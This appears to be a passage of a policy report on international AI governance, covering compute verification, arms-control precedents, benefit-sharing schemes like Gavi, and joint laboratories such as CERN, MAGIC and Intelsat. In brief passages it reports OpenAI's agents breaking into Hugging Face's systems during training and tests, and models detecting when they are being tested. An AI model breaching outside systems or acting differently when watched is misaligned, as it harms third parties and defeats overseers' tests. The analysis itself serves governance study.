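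Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone was worth about two years of ordinary progress. The MIRI draft restricts research because, if methods kept improving, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to keep falling until officials had to monitor home computers. But policing research would mean interviewing scientists and keeping track of their jobs. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, a small enough group to monitor, but a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers.

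The shrinking number of chips matters more under some agreements than others. If states agree only to test their most advanced models, a state that secretly trains a model on 3,200 chips gets roughly what its rivals had two years earlier, so cheating does not help it win a race. But if the model can help people make a biological weapon, it is as dangerous as it was two years before. And if a treaty has stopped everyone else, a small secret project can eventually overtake them. A halt therefore needs much better detection than a rule about testing does.

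### How people use the chips

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they still have to learn what its chips are doing, and its owner has good reasons not to show them. Anyone who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could run it without paying for its training. Inspectors might also see military or personal data. IAEA staff face criminal penalties for leaks, but a company or an army may not trust such penalties to deter a foreign inspector.

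Harack and colleagues propose a way to check computations without showing them to anyone. Suppose an American developer has promised not to train a model on instructions for making nerve agents, and Chinese officials want proof:

1. While the developer trains the model, trusted equipment turns each piece of code and data into a short string called a cryptographic commitment. Nobody can work out the original from the string, but anyone who later gets the original can confirm that the two match.
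2. The Chinese officials receive only the strings.
3. The developer sends the original code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both countries have built and guard together.
4. Computers there confirm that the originals match the strings, search them for the forbidden instructions, and report only whether the developer passed.

The developer could not later substitute harmless data, because it would not match. Officials could also keep their exact test secret, which would make it harder to evade.

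The strings could come from security features that some leading AI chips already have. But rival governments would have to trust the chips' makers, and nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Adding new features to future chips would take years. The alternative is to put separate devices on the network cables between chips. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so both sides could help make them or inspect them closely. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only several months of focused work, though the cost and difficulty of installing them widely are unknown.

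Overall, they concluded that states could not yet verify rules on data-centre computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They based this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers can train a model across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected verification to remain limited even after five years. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) still maintained that new tools could make AI governance credible without exposing the secrets of states or firms.

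Baker and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by a different route. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which might reveal a violation by itself:

| Layer | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Some exist; chips may come from untrusted suppliers |
| Devices on network cables | Need development; the strongest versions require redesigned equipment |
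| Power meters and other sensors | Need development; small violations can hide in measurement error |
| Whistleblower programmes | Could start soon; depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Could start soon; people may lie well |
| National intelligence | Already in use; other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Several layers are safer than one, because a cheat would have to defeat all of them. But Baker and colleagues warn that cheats could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. Their analysis is based on published work and 18 expert interviews, so it shows that the designs are plausible but doesn't show that they work.

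These studies also have some authors in common. Trager and Brundage, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, both contributed to the Oxford study by Harack and colleagues. Brundage also co-wrote the study by Baker and colleagues, and Scher contributed to the Oxford study and led the MIRI draft. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they came from separate groups.

### What inspectors would still miss

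Baker and colleagues cover only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. This limit protects ordinary users from intrusive checks, but it leaves out small models and small-scale use of powerful ones. The attacker in the blackout example needed only one account, and Baker and colleagues admit that a powerful model may be dangerous even if few people use it.

Inspectors could also confirm that a company had kept every rule and still miss a danger that the rules did not cover. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during OpenAI's own training and tests, and a check on the amount of computing used would probably have found nothing wrong. To prevent such a breach, the agreement would need rules on how developers contain their agents, and inspectors would have to test that containment.

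Tests of what a model can do can be unreliable, because some models detect when they are being tested. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate task from checking compliance. Even if inspectors can prove that a model scored below an agreed limit, someone still has to show that the limit makes people safer.

Scher and colleagues add that it is much easier to tell whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work, such as research on how to build its successor. In August 2025, they thought existing AI was not clearly capable enough for this to matter much. AI systems now do a growing share of the leading labs' research, so the difficulty of detecting such work has become a more serious problem.

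### Lessons from chemical and biological weapons

Ho and colleagues cite two arms control treaties as a warning that inspections are hard to negotiate. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has an organisation with its own inspectors. Its members have declared 97 former weapons factories, according to Scher and colleagues, and by 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Its members spent years negotiating an agreement on how to check compliance, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial and defence secrets.

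The technologies help to explain the difference. An army that wants chemical weapons usually needs tonnes of material and large plants to make it. A laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample, using the same equipment as a vaccine maker, and can destroy the evidence quickly. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention.

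Training the most advanced AI resembles making chemical weapons in that it needs large, expensive sites and equipment from a few suppliers, which inspectors can check. Running a copied model is harder to inspect because, like growing a microbe, it can be done with much less. Inspections could therefore be useful for an agreement on large training runs even if nobody found a way to police every use of AI. But training will also become harder to inspect as it needs fewer chips.

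The Chemical Weapons Convention also shows the limits of inspection. Syria joined in 2013 and declared its stocks, but the treaty's investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Members can also request a "challenge inspection" of another member on short notice, but none did in the convention's first 25 years. This right does little to deter cheating if governments are too cautious to use it.

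### Is verification practically impossible?

In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, called an IAEA for AI unlikely. He said that people who want a comprehensive ban have to explain how verification would work, and that verification is technically "practically impossible". He pointed out that developers may keep advanced work secret, and that AI has very many users, is often dual-use, spreads fast and can be part of many other systems.

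Most of these objections are good reasons to doubt that anyone could police the use of AI. They are weaker against inspecting the few places where companies train the largest models, because a 40-megawatt data centre is no harder to detect when millions of people use AI. The secrecy objection applies to both. Harack and colleagues offer a possible answer to it, but their answer depends on equipment that engineers had yet to develop in 2025.

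A trial could settle much of the disagreement. Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and "red teaming", in which experts try to defeat a system before a real cheat does. A convincing trial would use a working data centre with several thousand chips. One team would run the data centre and, on dates unknown to the inspectors, try to pass off forbidden training as permitted work. Another team would play dishonest inspectors and try to steal the model through the monitoring equipment. The organisers would count missed violations, false alarms and stolen secrets.

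The organisers would need enough attempts. If the inspectors caught 20 violations out of 20, the organisers could be 95% confident only that inspectors would miss fewer than about 14% in future. That is more than enough for a rule that needs only a 30% chance of discovery to enforce it. To show with the same confidence that inspectors would catch at least 97%, as the $10 trillion example requires, they would have to catch about 100 in a row.

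Hidden sites need a separate test. A government could secretly set up 1,000 to 3,000 chips and challenge an ally's intelligence service to find them within 100 days. If the ally failed repeatedly, a ban on large training runs would be unsafe even if inspectors could monitor known data centres perfectly. If the ally succeeded, and the inspectors also passed the first trial, Kozyulin's claim would be wrong for large-scale training, at least until methods improved further.

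The last stage would have to take place in one American and one Chinese data centre, because rivals trust each other less than allies do. Engineers from both countries would first take apart and examine the devices. If both governments let the inspectors in, this stage would test the equipment against the people most determined to defeat it.

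## The case for sharing access to advanced AI

Inspections and trade bans put pressure on states. The Frontier AI Collaborative would offer them something they want. Ho and colleagues describe a partnership of governments and companies that would buy access to advanced AI from its developers, or pay them to create suitable systems, and then distribute the technology. (It could also build frontier models itself, like a joint laboratory.)

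The Collaborative could bring useful AI to people the market serves badly. It could also give a coalition of states legitimate access to powerful AI, as a reward for accepting rules and as a defence against misuse. Ho and colleagues call this second purpose more speculative.

### People the market serves badly

Ho and colleagues expect commercial AI to fail some societies because it does not suit them, costs too much or comes with too many restrictions. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), gives some evidence for each reason. Developers optimise most leading models for English speakers. In January 2025, ChatGPT Plus cost $20 a month worldwide, at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies that sell access over the internet usually keep the model's weights, so a developer in Nairobi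 can use the model but make only limited changes to it.

Companies may solve part of the price problem themselves. Netflix and Amazon's cloud service already charge less in some countries, because they earn more by selling at a lower price than by losing the customer. In August 2025 OpenAI introduced a plan in India that costs less than $5 a month. But no company has a commercial reason to serve people who can pay almost nothing.

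Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, make a moral case for sharing access to advanced technology that does not depend on market failure. They argue that everyone has a claim to benefit materially from such technology, and they compare two inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, kept their obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations while women and babies died in difficult births. Volvo let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that their argument from human rights loses force once people's basic needs are met, and that AI is not yet necessary for meeting most of those needs. They leave open how to distribute the benefits, though Volvo's example suggests that doing so does not always require an international organisation.

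### Access as a reward and a defence

The more speculative purpose is to change how states behave. Members of the Collaborative might get its technology only if they regulated AI more strictly or limited its military use. In the earlier trade example, state G would lose $7 billion a year by staying out of the certification scheme but would pay $9 billion to join. Access worth more than $2 billion a year would make joining the better choice for G.

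However, G has 30% of the world market for AI products and probably builds good models of its own. Access is worth most to states with little AI, whose participation matters least for safety.

Ho and colleagues also hope that a neutral coalition with powerful AI would make it less disastrous for a state to fall behind in a race. But Dennis and colleagues cite a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology with a lagging state can bring it close enough to the leader to make racing worthwhile.

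The defensive use is easier to justify. The Collaborative could help engineers repair power grids, as in the blackout example, and let experts study a new model's dangerous abilities before similar models became common.

The two purposes conflict when a poor country's government rejects the rules. A development programme would still supply that country's clinics, but a reward works only if the Collaborative withholds it from those who refuse. Dennis and colleagues warn that powerful states could also use access to extract unrelated concessions. It would probably be best to leave medical and educational tools out of the bargain.

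### How Gavi pays for vaccines

Ho and colleagues cite Gavi as their main precedent for serving poor countries. Gavi has negotiated bulk contracts and used an advance market commitment, a promise to pay a set price for a product if companies make it.

*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) explains why companies need such a promise. Once a company has built a factory to supply poor countries, buyers can press it to sell for little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this will build too small a factory or none at all.

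In 2007 Italy, the United Kingdom, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia. Gavi wanted 200 million doses a year. A company that promised to supply a share of those doses for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each, would receive the same share of the $1.5 billion as a bonus on its early sales.

In March 2010 the drug company GSK promised 30 million doses a year, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*. That was 15% of the target, so GSK was entitled to 15% of the fund, or $225 million. At an extra $3.50 a dose, the bonus would cover about 64 million of the 300 million doses in the contract:

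| Doses | Price per dose | Payment to GSK |
|---|---|---|
| First 64 million | $7.00 | $450 million |
| Other 236 million | $3.50 | $825 million |
| All 300 million | $4.25 on average | $1.275 billion |

GSK later lowered the basic price to $3.05, so the real total was somewhat smaller. Rich countries were paying more than $70 a dose in 2009, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *GAVI, Gates Deploy Industry-Favoured Incentive for Vaccines to Poor Countries* (2009).

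Gavi tied each supplier's share of the bonus fund to the number of doses it promised to supply. If Gavi had simply added $3.50 to every dose, a single supplier could have run a small factory and slowly collected the whole fund.

By 2020 companies had developed three vaccines under the scheme, and Kremer and colleagues estimated that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives. Although they helped design the scheme, they are cautious about crediting it, because nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best comparison is with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought in the same period without an advance commitment. In the countries Gavi supports, coverage caught up with the world average almost five years sooner for pneumococcus than for rotavirus. That is encouraging, but the difference could have many other causes.

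The MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, thought Gavi had paid too much because its negotiators knew too little about the companies' costs. Kremer and colleagues reply that offering too little is the worse mistake. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price had even a 4% chance of driving the companies away. But they accept that at least one company would probably have taken less, and in 2020 the Serum Institute of India agreed to supply its vaccine for $2. A buyer of AI would face the same problem, because few companies make the best models and they do not publish their running costs.

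The Collaborative could, for example, promise to pay for a medical assistant that works well in Hausa and Amharic, once independent experts had tested it. The bonus would need to depend on how many people the company could serve, because running a model for millions of users takes a lot of computing power. Contracts would also need to be much shorter than those for vaccines, because few people would want to use a language model from three years ago, while a vaccine from 2010 still protects children. A price cap that looks generous today may also soon be above the market price.

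Gavi also depends on its donors. Lower-income countries immunised a record 73 million children with Gavi-supported vaccines in 2025, but the World Health Organization and UNICEF warned that funding shortfalls could reverse the gains, according to allAfrica's *Who, Unicef Warn Funding Gap Could Reverse Immunisation Gains in Poorer Countries* (2026). The US Congress had set aside $600 million for 2025 and 2026, but Gavi still had to wait for the government to say that it intended to release the money. Interruptions could do more immediate damage with AI, because a clinic that relies on a subsidised model loses it when the payments stop, whereas children who have already been vaccinated stay protected.

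### The Global Fund and the nuclear fuel bank

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria bases its grants on countries' own plans. A committee in each country, with members from government, charities and affected communities, applies for money, and independent experts review the application. An AI body that worked this way could pay for electricity or teacher training if a country needed those more than an AI model. This approach would probably suit countries with very different needs better than a single bulk contract.

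The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank is closer to offering access in return for accepting rules. The agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, about enough to fill one large reactor. A country that accepts IAEA safeguards can buy from it if exceptional circumstances cut off its normal supply. This backup supply gives countries less reason to build enrichment plants, which could also produce material for bombs.

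The bank is fairly safe because nobody can make a bomb from this fuel without enriching it further, and because a reactor uses it up. A model that people use over the internet is similar in one respect, since the provider can cut off a user who misbehaves. Giving away the weights is more like giving away the enrichment plant. (The Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, another of Ho and colleagues' precedents, would have controlled the dangerous plants themselves.)

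Reactor fuel can be distinguished from bomb material by measuring how enriched the uranium is. General-purpose AI has no similar dividing line between safe and dangerous capabilities, because the same knowledge of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

### What people need besides access

About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, according to Dennis and colleagues. In sub-Saharan Africa, only 37% of people were online in 2023, and one study there found that 47% of urban residents had access, compared with 12% of rural residents. A clinic without a connection or steady electricity cannot benefit from a free model. Skilled people also leave, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022.

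Gavi dealt with a similar problem by requiring countries to reach 70% coverage with an older combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough before they could get the pneumococcal vaccine through the scheme. Countries that met this requirement probably already had the necessary nurses and refrigerators. An AI body could likewise require clinics to have electricity and an internet connection before it pays for software. The countries with the weakest infrastructure would then wait longest, unless someone also paid for these basics.

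Ho and colleagues recognise that these obstacles "run much deeper than access alone". A rough calculation helps to explain their doubts about the Collaborative as a development programme. In 2024 an American-led partnership pledged $100 million for AI access and skills in developing countries. In early 2025, moderate use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model, cost about $18 a month through its developer interface, so $100 million would have bought a year's use for about 460,000 people. At Gavi's original basic price of $10.50 for three doses, the same money would have bought pneumococcal vaccine for 9.5 million children, not counting the cost of delivery. The comparison may shift in AI's favour, because AI prices have fallen quickly and one subscription can serve a whole clinic, but the Collaborative would still need to show results that justify taking money from vaccines.

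### Do the safeguards leave enough to share?

The other difficulty is that the most useful models may also be dangerous to spread. Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative should have a clear mandate, and that its members should understand the risks of its models well enough to accept limits on their use. They also suggest that it should restrict the movement of model weights. It may also have to exclude states likely to use AI for "non-peaceful" purposes, or admit only those that join a governance regime.

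Taken literally, the exclusion would rule out the United States and China, the two leading AI states, because their armed forces use AI. A more practical rule would forbid military use of the Collaborative's own technology, though members would need a way to verify compliance.

Keeping the weights secret also brings back one of the problems the Collaborative is meant to solve. Local developers who can use a model only through a controlled connection are not much better off than a company's ordinary customers. The Collaborative could let them train a model on their own data while keeping the weights on its own computers. This would allow many useful changes, such as better performance in a neglected language, but developers would still need the Collaborative's permission and a working connection.

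These limits seem acceptable for most development work. A teacher or farmer rarely needs the newest model, and a tool can identify crop diseases without being able to explain how to make nerve agents. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting with digital infrastructure and such applications because they carry little risk.

The safeguards leave the coalition of states with much less. A model that can find weaknesses in a power grid can also help someone attack it, and Ho and colleagues warn that protective systems may carry an exceptional risk of misuse. Some defensive work could still go ahead. In the blackout example, the Collaborative could confirm that C's engineers worked for the grid operator, let them use the model over a monitored connection and check that they tested only their own equipment. This supervised service would help C, but it would not give C the control over powerful AI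 that a coalition might hope for.

### Funds and regional computing pools

In 2024 the UN's advisory body on AI recommended a global fund for AI, to which governments and companies could contribute money or resources such as computing power. Getting them to contribute would be difficult. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

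They also discuss the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold. A company might agree more readily before it has made the money, but it can become less willing to keep a voluntary promise as the sums grow. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and promised the excess to its non-profit parent, but abandoned the cap when it restructured in 2025.

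A newer idea is to share computing power. In October 2026, Nigeria proposed that African countries pool theirs for research too large for any one of them (Whitehead, *Nigeria Proposes Pooling Africa's Compute for Large-Scale AI Work*, 2026). A month later, participants at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of GPUs, the chips that run most AI. They also called for more investment in AI capacity in the global South (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

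Pooling chips helps because researchers need a lot of computing power for short periods. If Africa's 54 countries divided 1,000 advanced chips equally, each would have about 18. If they took turns, each could use all 1,000 for almost a week every year.

A pool of that size could adapt existing models to local languages and run them for hospitals and schools, but it would be too small to train a frontier model. At the speed assumed in the previous section, 1,000 chips can do about 10²⁴ operations in a month, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about eight years.

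Even this modest pool would need supervision, since Trager and colleagues suggested that developers might need a licence at 10²⁴ operations. Dennis and colleagues note that cloud companies could classify their customers' computing jobs to detect risky training, and the operators of a regional pool could do the same. The pool's members would also have to agree on whose projects come first and trust the host country not to cut them off.

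### What free models change

Much of the technology is already freely available. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run and retrain them. Dennis and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best open-weight models were fairly close to the best closed ones.

A gap that small weakens the case for a body that mainly buys access to models. Open weights remove most of the restrictions on local developers, as Volvo's open patent did for carmakers, and leave no licence fee to negotiate. But someone still has to pay for the computers, and a model that handles Hausa badly will improve only if someone collects the data and retrains it. A distributor could therefore do more good by providing computing power, data and training, which makes regional pools look more useful than bulk subscriptions. It might still need contracts with developers, because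 a company that publishes its weights today can keep its next model closed.

Free models also reduce the value of access as a reward. A state that refuses to join the Collaborative can download a model that is almost as good and be only about three months behind. That delay may matter to an army or an intelligence service, but it is unlikely to persuade a health ministry to support joining.

Open models also weaken the main objection to sharing, which is the risk of misuse. If criminals can already download a model nearly as capable as the Collaborative's, a supervised service adds little danger. The existing danger remains, and much of it now depends on the developers who publish weights. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. If the Collaborative withholds a dangerous model, it may delay misuse by only a few months, so rules on which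 weights developers may publish would matter more than the Collaborative's decisions to withhold models.

This strengthens the defensive argument. A country without AI companies has to expect attackers to have nearly the best tools, and early access to a closed model would give its engineers perhaps three months to find weaknesses before those attackers caught up. That is long enough to fix a lot of software, but an electricity company may need years to replace the old control equipment in its substations.

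## The case for a joint laboratory

Early access to a model helps engineers find weaknesses in a power grid, but it does not make the model harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues proposed the AI Safety Project to research how to make models themselves safer. Its researchers would have pooled computing power, a staff of engineers and access to companies' models, and they would look for ways to detect dangerous abilities, make models more reliable and respond to accidents.

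Ho and colleagues expected governments already worried about AI, such as those of the United States and Britain, to start the Project with companies and charities. Other countries would join later, so that developers around the world would take its findings seriously. The Project was modelled on CERN and the fusion project ITER, which are intergovernmental organisations. It would not have to be one itself, because much of the expertise is in companies and charities.

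### Why companies may do too little safety research

Ho and colleagues call AI safety a public good, meaning something that people can use without paying for it and without leaving less for others. Suppose a better way of detecting deception in AI models would cost $50 million to develop and save each of ten companies $10 million in accidents. Together the companies would save $100 million, so the research is worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $40 million, while its nine rivals would benefit for free.

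The argument is weaker for safety research that customers will pay for. A bank will pay more for a model that follows instructions, so companies already have a reason to work on that. They have less reason to fund research that protects people who are not their customers, such as the victims of the blackout in the earlier example.

Governments, like companies, are tempted to let others fund research. If Britain pays for research and publishes it, France can read it for free. A joint laboratory solves this problem only if its members commit to funding it.

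### What CERN and ITER cost

Twelve states founded CERN in 1954, and by mid-2025 it had 25 members. Each has one vote on the governing council and pays according to its national income. These contributions total about 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year. CERN's founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to make its results public, so countries that pay nothing can still use them.

CERN's best-known machine, the Large Hadron Collider, was late and over budget, though not ruinously. It was originally budgeted at 2.6 billion francs and due for completion in 2005. A 2001 review found an overrun of about 480 million francs, or 18%. The first beam circulated in September 2008, almost 14 years after CERN's council approved the project, and nine days later an electrical fault stopped the collider for more than a year.

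ITER is a fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, so rivals can evidently share a laboratory. The EU pays about 45% of the construction cost and the others about 9% each. Members contribute mostly by making parts in their own factories, so much of the money is spent in their own countries. Every member gets access to the technology the project produces.

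That arrangement has been expensive and slow. In 2006 the members expected to spend about €5 billion and switch the reactor on in 2016. By 2024 the estimate had passed €20 billion, and managers expected research to begin in 2034. Parts from different countries have to fit together precisely, and ITER's managers cannot simply replace a slow supplier when that supplier is a member state.

An AI laboratory could avoid much of this by collecting money, as CERN does, and renting or buying chips that already exist. It could then start work within months. The negotiations would probably take longest. ITER's members signed their agreement 21 years after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev suggested a joint fusion project to Ronald Reagan.

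### Taking researchers away from the companies

A well-funded laboratory would probably hire some of its staff from AI companies. Ho and colleagues worry that safety research may work best close to the people who build the models. A researcher inside a company can learn how colleagues are training the next model and object before its release, while an outsider may see only the finished product.

Ho and colleagues suggest giving company researchers dual appointments or advisory roles at the Project. This would keep some expertise in the companies, but someone with two employers might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrassed one of them. The Project would need clear rules on publication before it hired anyone this way.

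The problem would also shrink if companies treated safety as a routine practice, with its own staff, separate from research. And the Project might not need to take many people from companies. Ho and colleagues hope its reputation and computing power would attract researchers who would not otherwise work on safety. University scientists are obvious candidates, since few can afford large experiments.

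### Which research needs a model's weights

Companies have good commercial reasons to refuse outside researchers access to their models. A visiting researcher could copy a model's weights, and even someone who can only send the model questions may be able to train a cheaper imitation on the answers. Such copying could also spread dangerous technology.

Ho and colleagues propose restricting the Project's membership, dividing up sensitive information and reviewing research internally. They also point out that different kinds of research need different access. Testers can do much of their work through an interface, but interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, need its weights and design. Research on training methods also requires changing the weights, though a developer could offer a controlled service for this.

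| Research | What researchers do | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Set tasks, such as finding a flaw in software | Interface |
| Red teaming | Try to get around the model's safeguards | Interface |
| Interpretability | Trace how the model produces an answer | Weights and design, perhaps of an older model |
| Training methods | Retrain the model and compare its behaviour | Weights or a controlled retraining service |

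Older models are less commercially sensitive, but they cannot replace newer ones in every study. A researcher studying how newer models recognise that they are being tested, for instance, needs a model that can do this.

Access is less of an obstacle than it seemed in 2023, because interpretability researchers can use open-weight models to study nearly current systems without anyone's permission. But researchers still cannot see how a particular company trained a closed model, which could matter a great deal after an incident like the Hugging Face breach.

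### A single laboratory with a monopoly

Many supporters of a "CERN for AI" want the laboratory to build frontier models itself. It would then not depend on companies for access to models, but it could speed up development or give its controllers enormous power. The Safety Project would pose less of both risks because it would mainly study existing models.

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single, very secure laboratory with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Member countries would ban training runs above roughly 10²⁴ operations outside the laboratory, and cloud companies would have to block them. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue as before.

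The main argument for a joint laboratory is that checking a finished model may be too late, because its abilities can improve rapidly during training. The proposed laboratory, MAGIC, would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs that people could understand and prove safe. If it found none, it would stop building models until someone had a better idea.

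The ban is also meant to address the fear that a new laboratory would speed up development. *Taking control* (2023), which also argues for MAGIC, adds that a global cap on computing power would let the laboratory study dangerous systems without joining a race. This is a good answer if the ban works, but a data centre with only about 1,000 advanced chips could exceed the limit in little more than a month, and inspectors might not find it.

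Hausenloy and colleagues are less convincing on power. They would open membership to all countries and share the benefits, but limit the most sensitive research to a smaller group. Countries outside that group would have to trust the people inside it, with no rival laboratory to check their work. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They offer a network of fewer than ten laboratories as an alternative, though this would be harder to secure and control.

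MAGIC would vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries, because a technique that gets the same ability from a smaller, more understandable model might also make the largest models much more powerful. The Safety Project would have the same problem, so unlike CERN, it could not publish all its research.

Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside whether governments would agree to any of this.

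### The Intelsat model

A 2025 paper from the British research organisation Forethought, William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*, gives much more attention to what the United States might accept. It uses Intelsat, the body that built the first global system of communications satellites, as a model for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that equals the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant mental work.

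In the early 1960s the United States could have built a satellite network without its allies. It chose a joint project partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and partly because it expected the telephone company AT&T to build a monopoly that served only rich countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat in August 1964, two years after Congress passed the necessary law. Intelsat had worldwide coverage by 1969.

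Each country's share of the votes depended on its use of the system. The United States began with 60.1% and could never fall below 50.5%, but 14 kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and contracts, the further share needed fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so European countries could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely.

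The allies accepted American control because it was temporary. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the American share at 40% and required the American company that managed the system to give up that role.

MacAskill and Hadshar did not claim that a joint AGI project was desirable, but MacAskill tentatively did in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note with a draft treaty. Under this proposal, the United States would hold 52% of the project's equity, and eight other founders (Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea) would share 15%. Other countries and companies would hold the rest, but only countries could vote. All members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work.

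The United States could make ordinary decisions alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, so any four of the nine founders could stop a release.

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* contains a strong objection to projects of this kind. A government can watch a private company that builds AGI and take it over if necessary, but nothing similar restrains a project that governments run themselves.

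MacAskill replies that the governments should be able to restrain each other. Leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and if engineers can make it work, each founder would hold an encrypted part of the model's weights, which could be used only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. These measures offer better protection than voting rules alone, but half of the data centres would be in the United States, and computers must decrypt the weights to run the model. A determined American government might be able to copy the decrypted weights before anyone shut down the data centres.

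*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes further internal protections, including specialist auditors, a risk team independent of the managers, and a plan for responding to attempts to seize power from within. These protections could expose such an attempt early, but someone with enough power would still have to stop it.

MacAskill accepts the objection that the project would make AGI arrive sooner, because it would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. But its developers would be far enough ahead to pause for several months at a dangerous moment. That seems a reasonable exchange only if the project really has such a lead. A three-month lead, which closed models now have over open ones, would disappear during a single pause. China would be welcome to join but would not be a founder, and MacAskill lists a race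 or conflict with China among the plan's main risks.

### European plans for a "CERN for AI"

European supporters of a joint laboratory are more worried about dependence on other countries. *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, set out a plan for a laboratory to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI. It estimated the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. The initial members would be European countries and trusted partners such as Canada.

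The laboratory would fund outside teams and keep the most sensitive work in-house. It would research ways to understand models and make them reliable, then build the most promising designs at scale. The centre argues that unreliable AI is one reason European companies use the technology less than American ones, and that better safety research would therefore also help the economy.

A European laboratory would probably spread power beyond the leading American and Chinese companies, but it could also speed up the race by adding another competitor. The proposed safeguards are two independent expert boards, one to keep the laboratory to its mission and one to advise on scaling and release. But the boards could only advise, and member governments that had spent €30 billion might be reluctant to hold back a model that was ready to sell.

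The European Commission has backed the idea of a "CERN for AI", but its early efforts were much smaller. A critic complained in Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* that they fell far short of a proper European research centre. In its *Raise the bar submission*, the Centre for Future Generations was more hopeful about one of them, a planned resource for AI in science called RAISE. The Centre thought RAISE could provide the research hub if the Commission designed it well.

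A larger attempt began on 2 December 2026, when Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission, according to Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). It will combine public computing power with private investment in a non-profit laboratory. Private partners have promised €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding exceeds €1 billion and that work will start in the second quarter of 2027.

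That is about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations thought necessary. The new laboratory is also meant to reduce Europe's reliance on American and Chinese models, so it resembles a competitor to the leading companies more than it resembles the Safety Project.

### The network of safety institutes

Governments have so far cooperated on safety research by linking national bodies that remain under national control. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco.

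The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the network's first joint test, on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that small differences in method could noticeably change a model's score. In a second exercise, which covered two models in ten languages, safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In 2025 members tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking ability, focusing more on how to run such tests than on how the agents scored.

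These results are modest but useful, because two countries that get different scores for the same model cannot easily rely on each other's tests. But the models in the first two exercises had open weights, so the exercises did not show whether companies would share their secrets with an international body.

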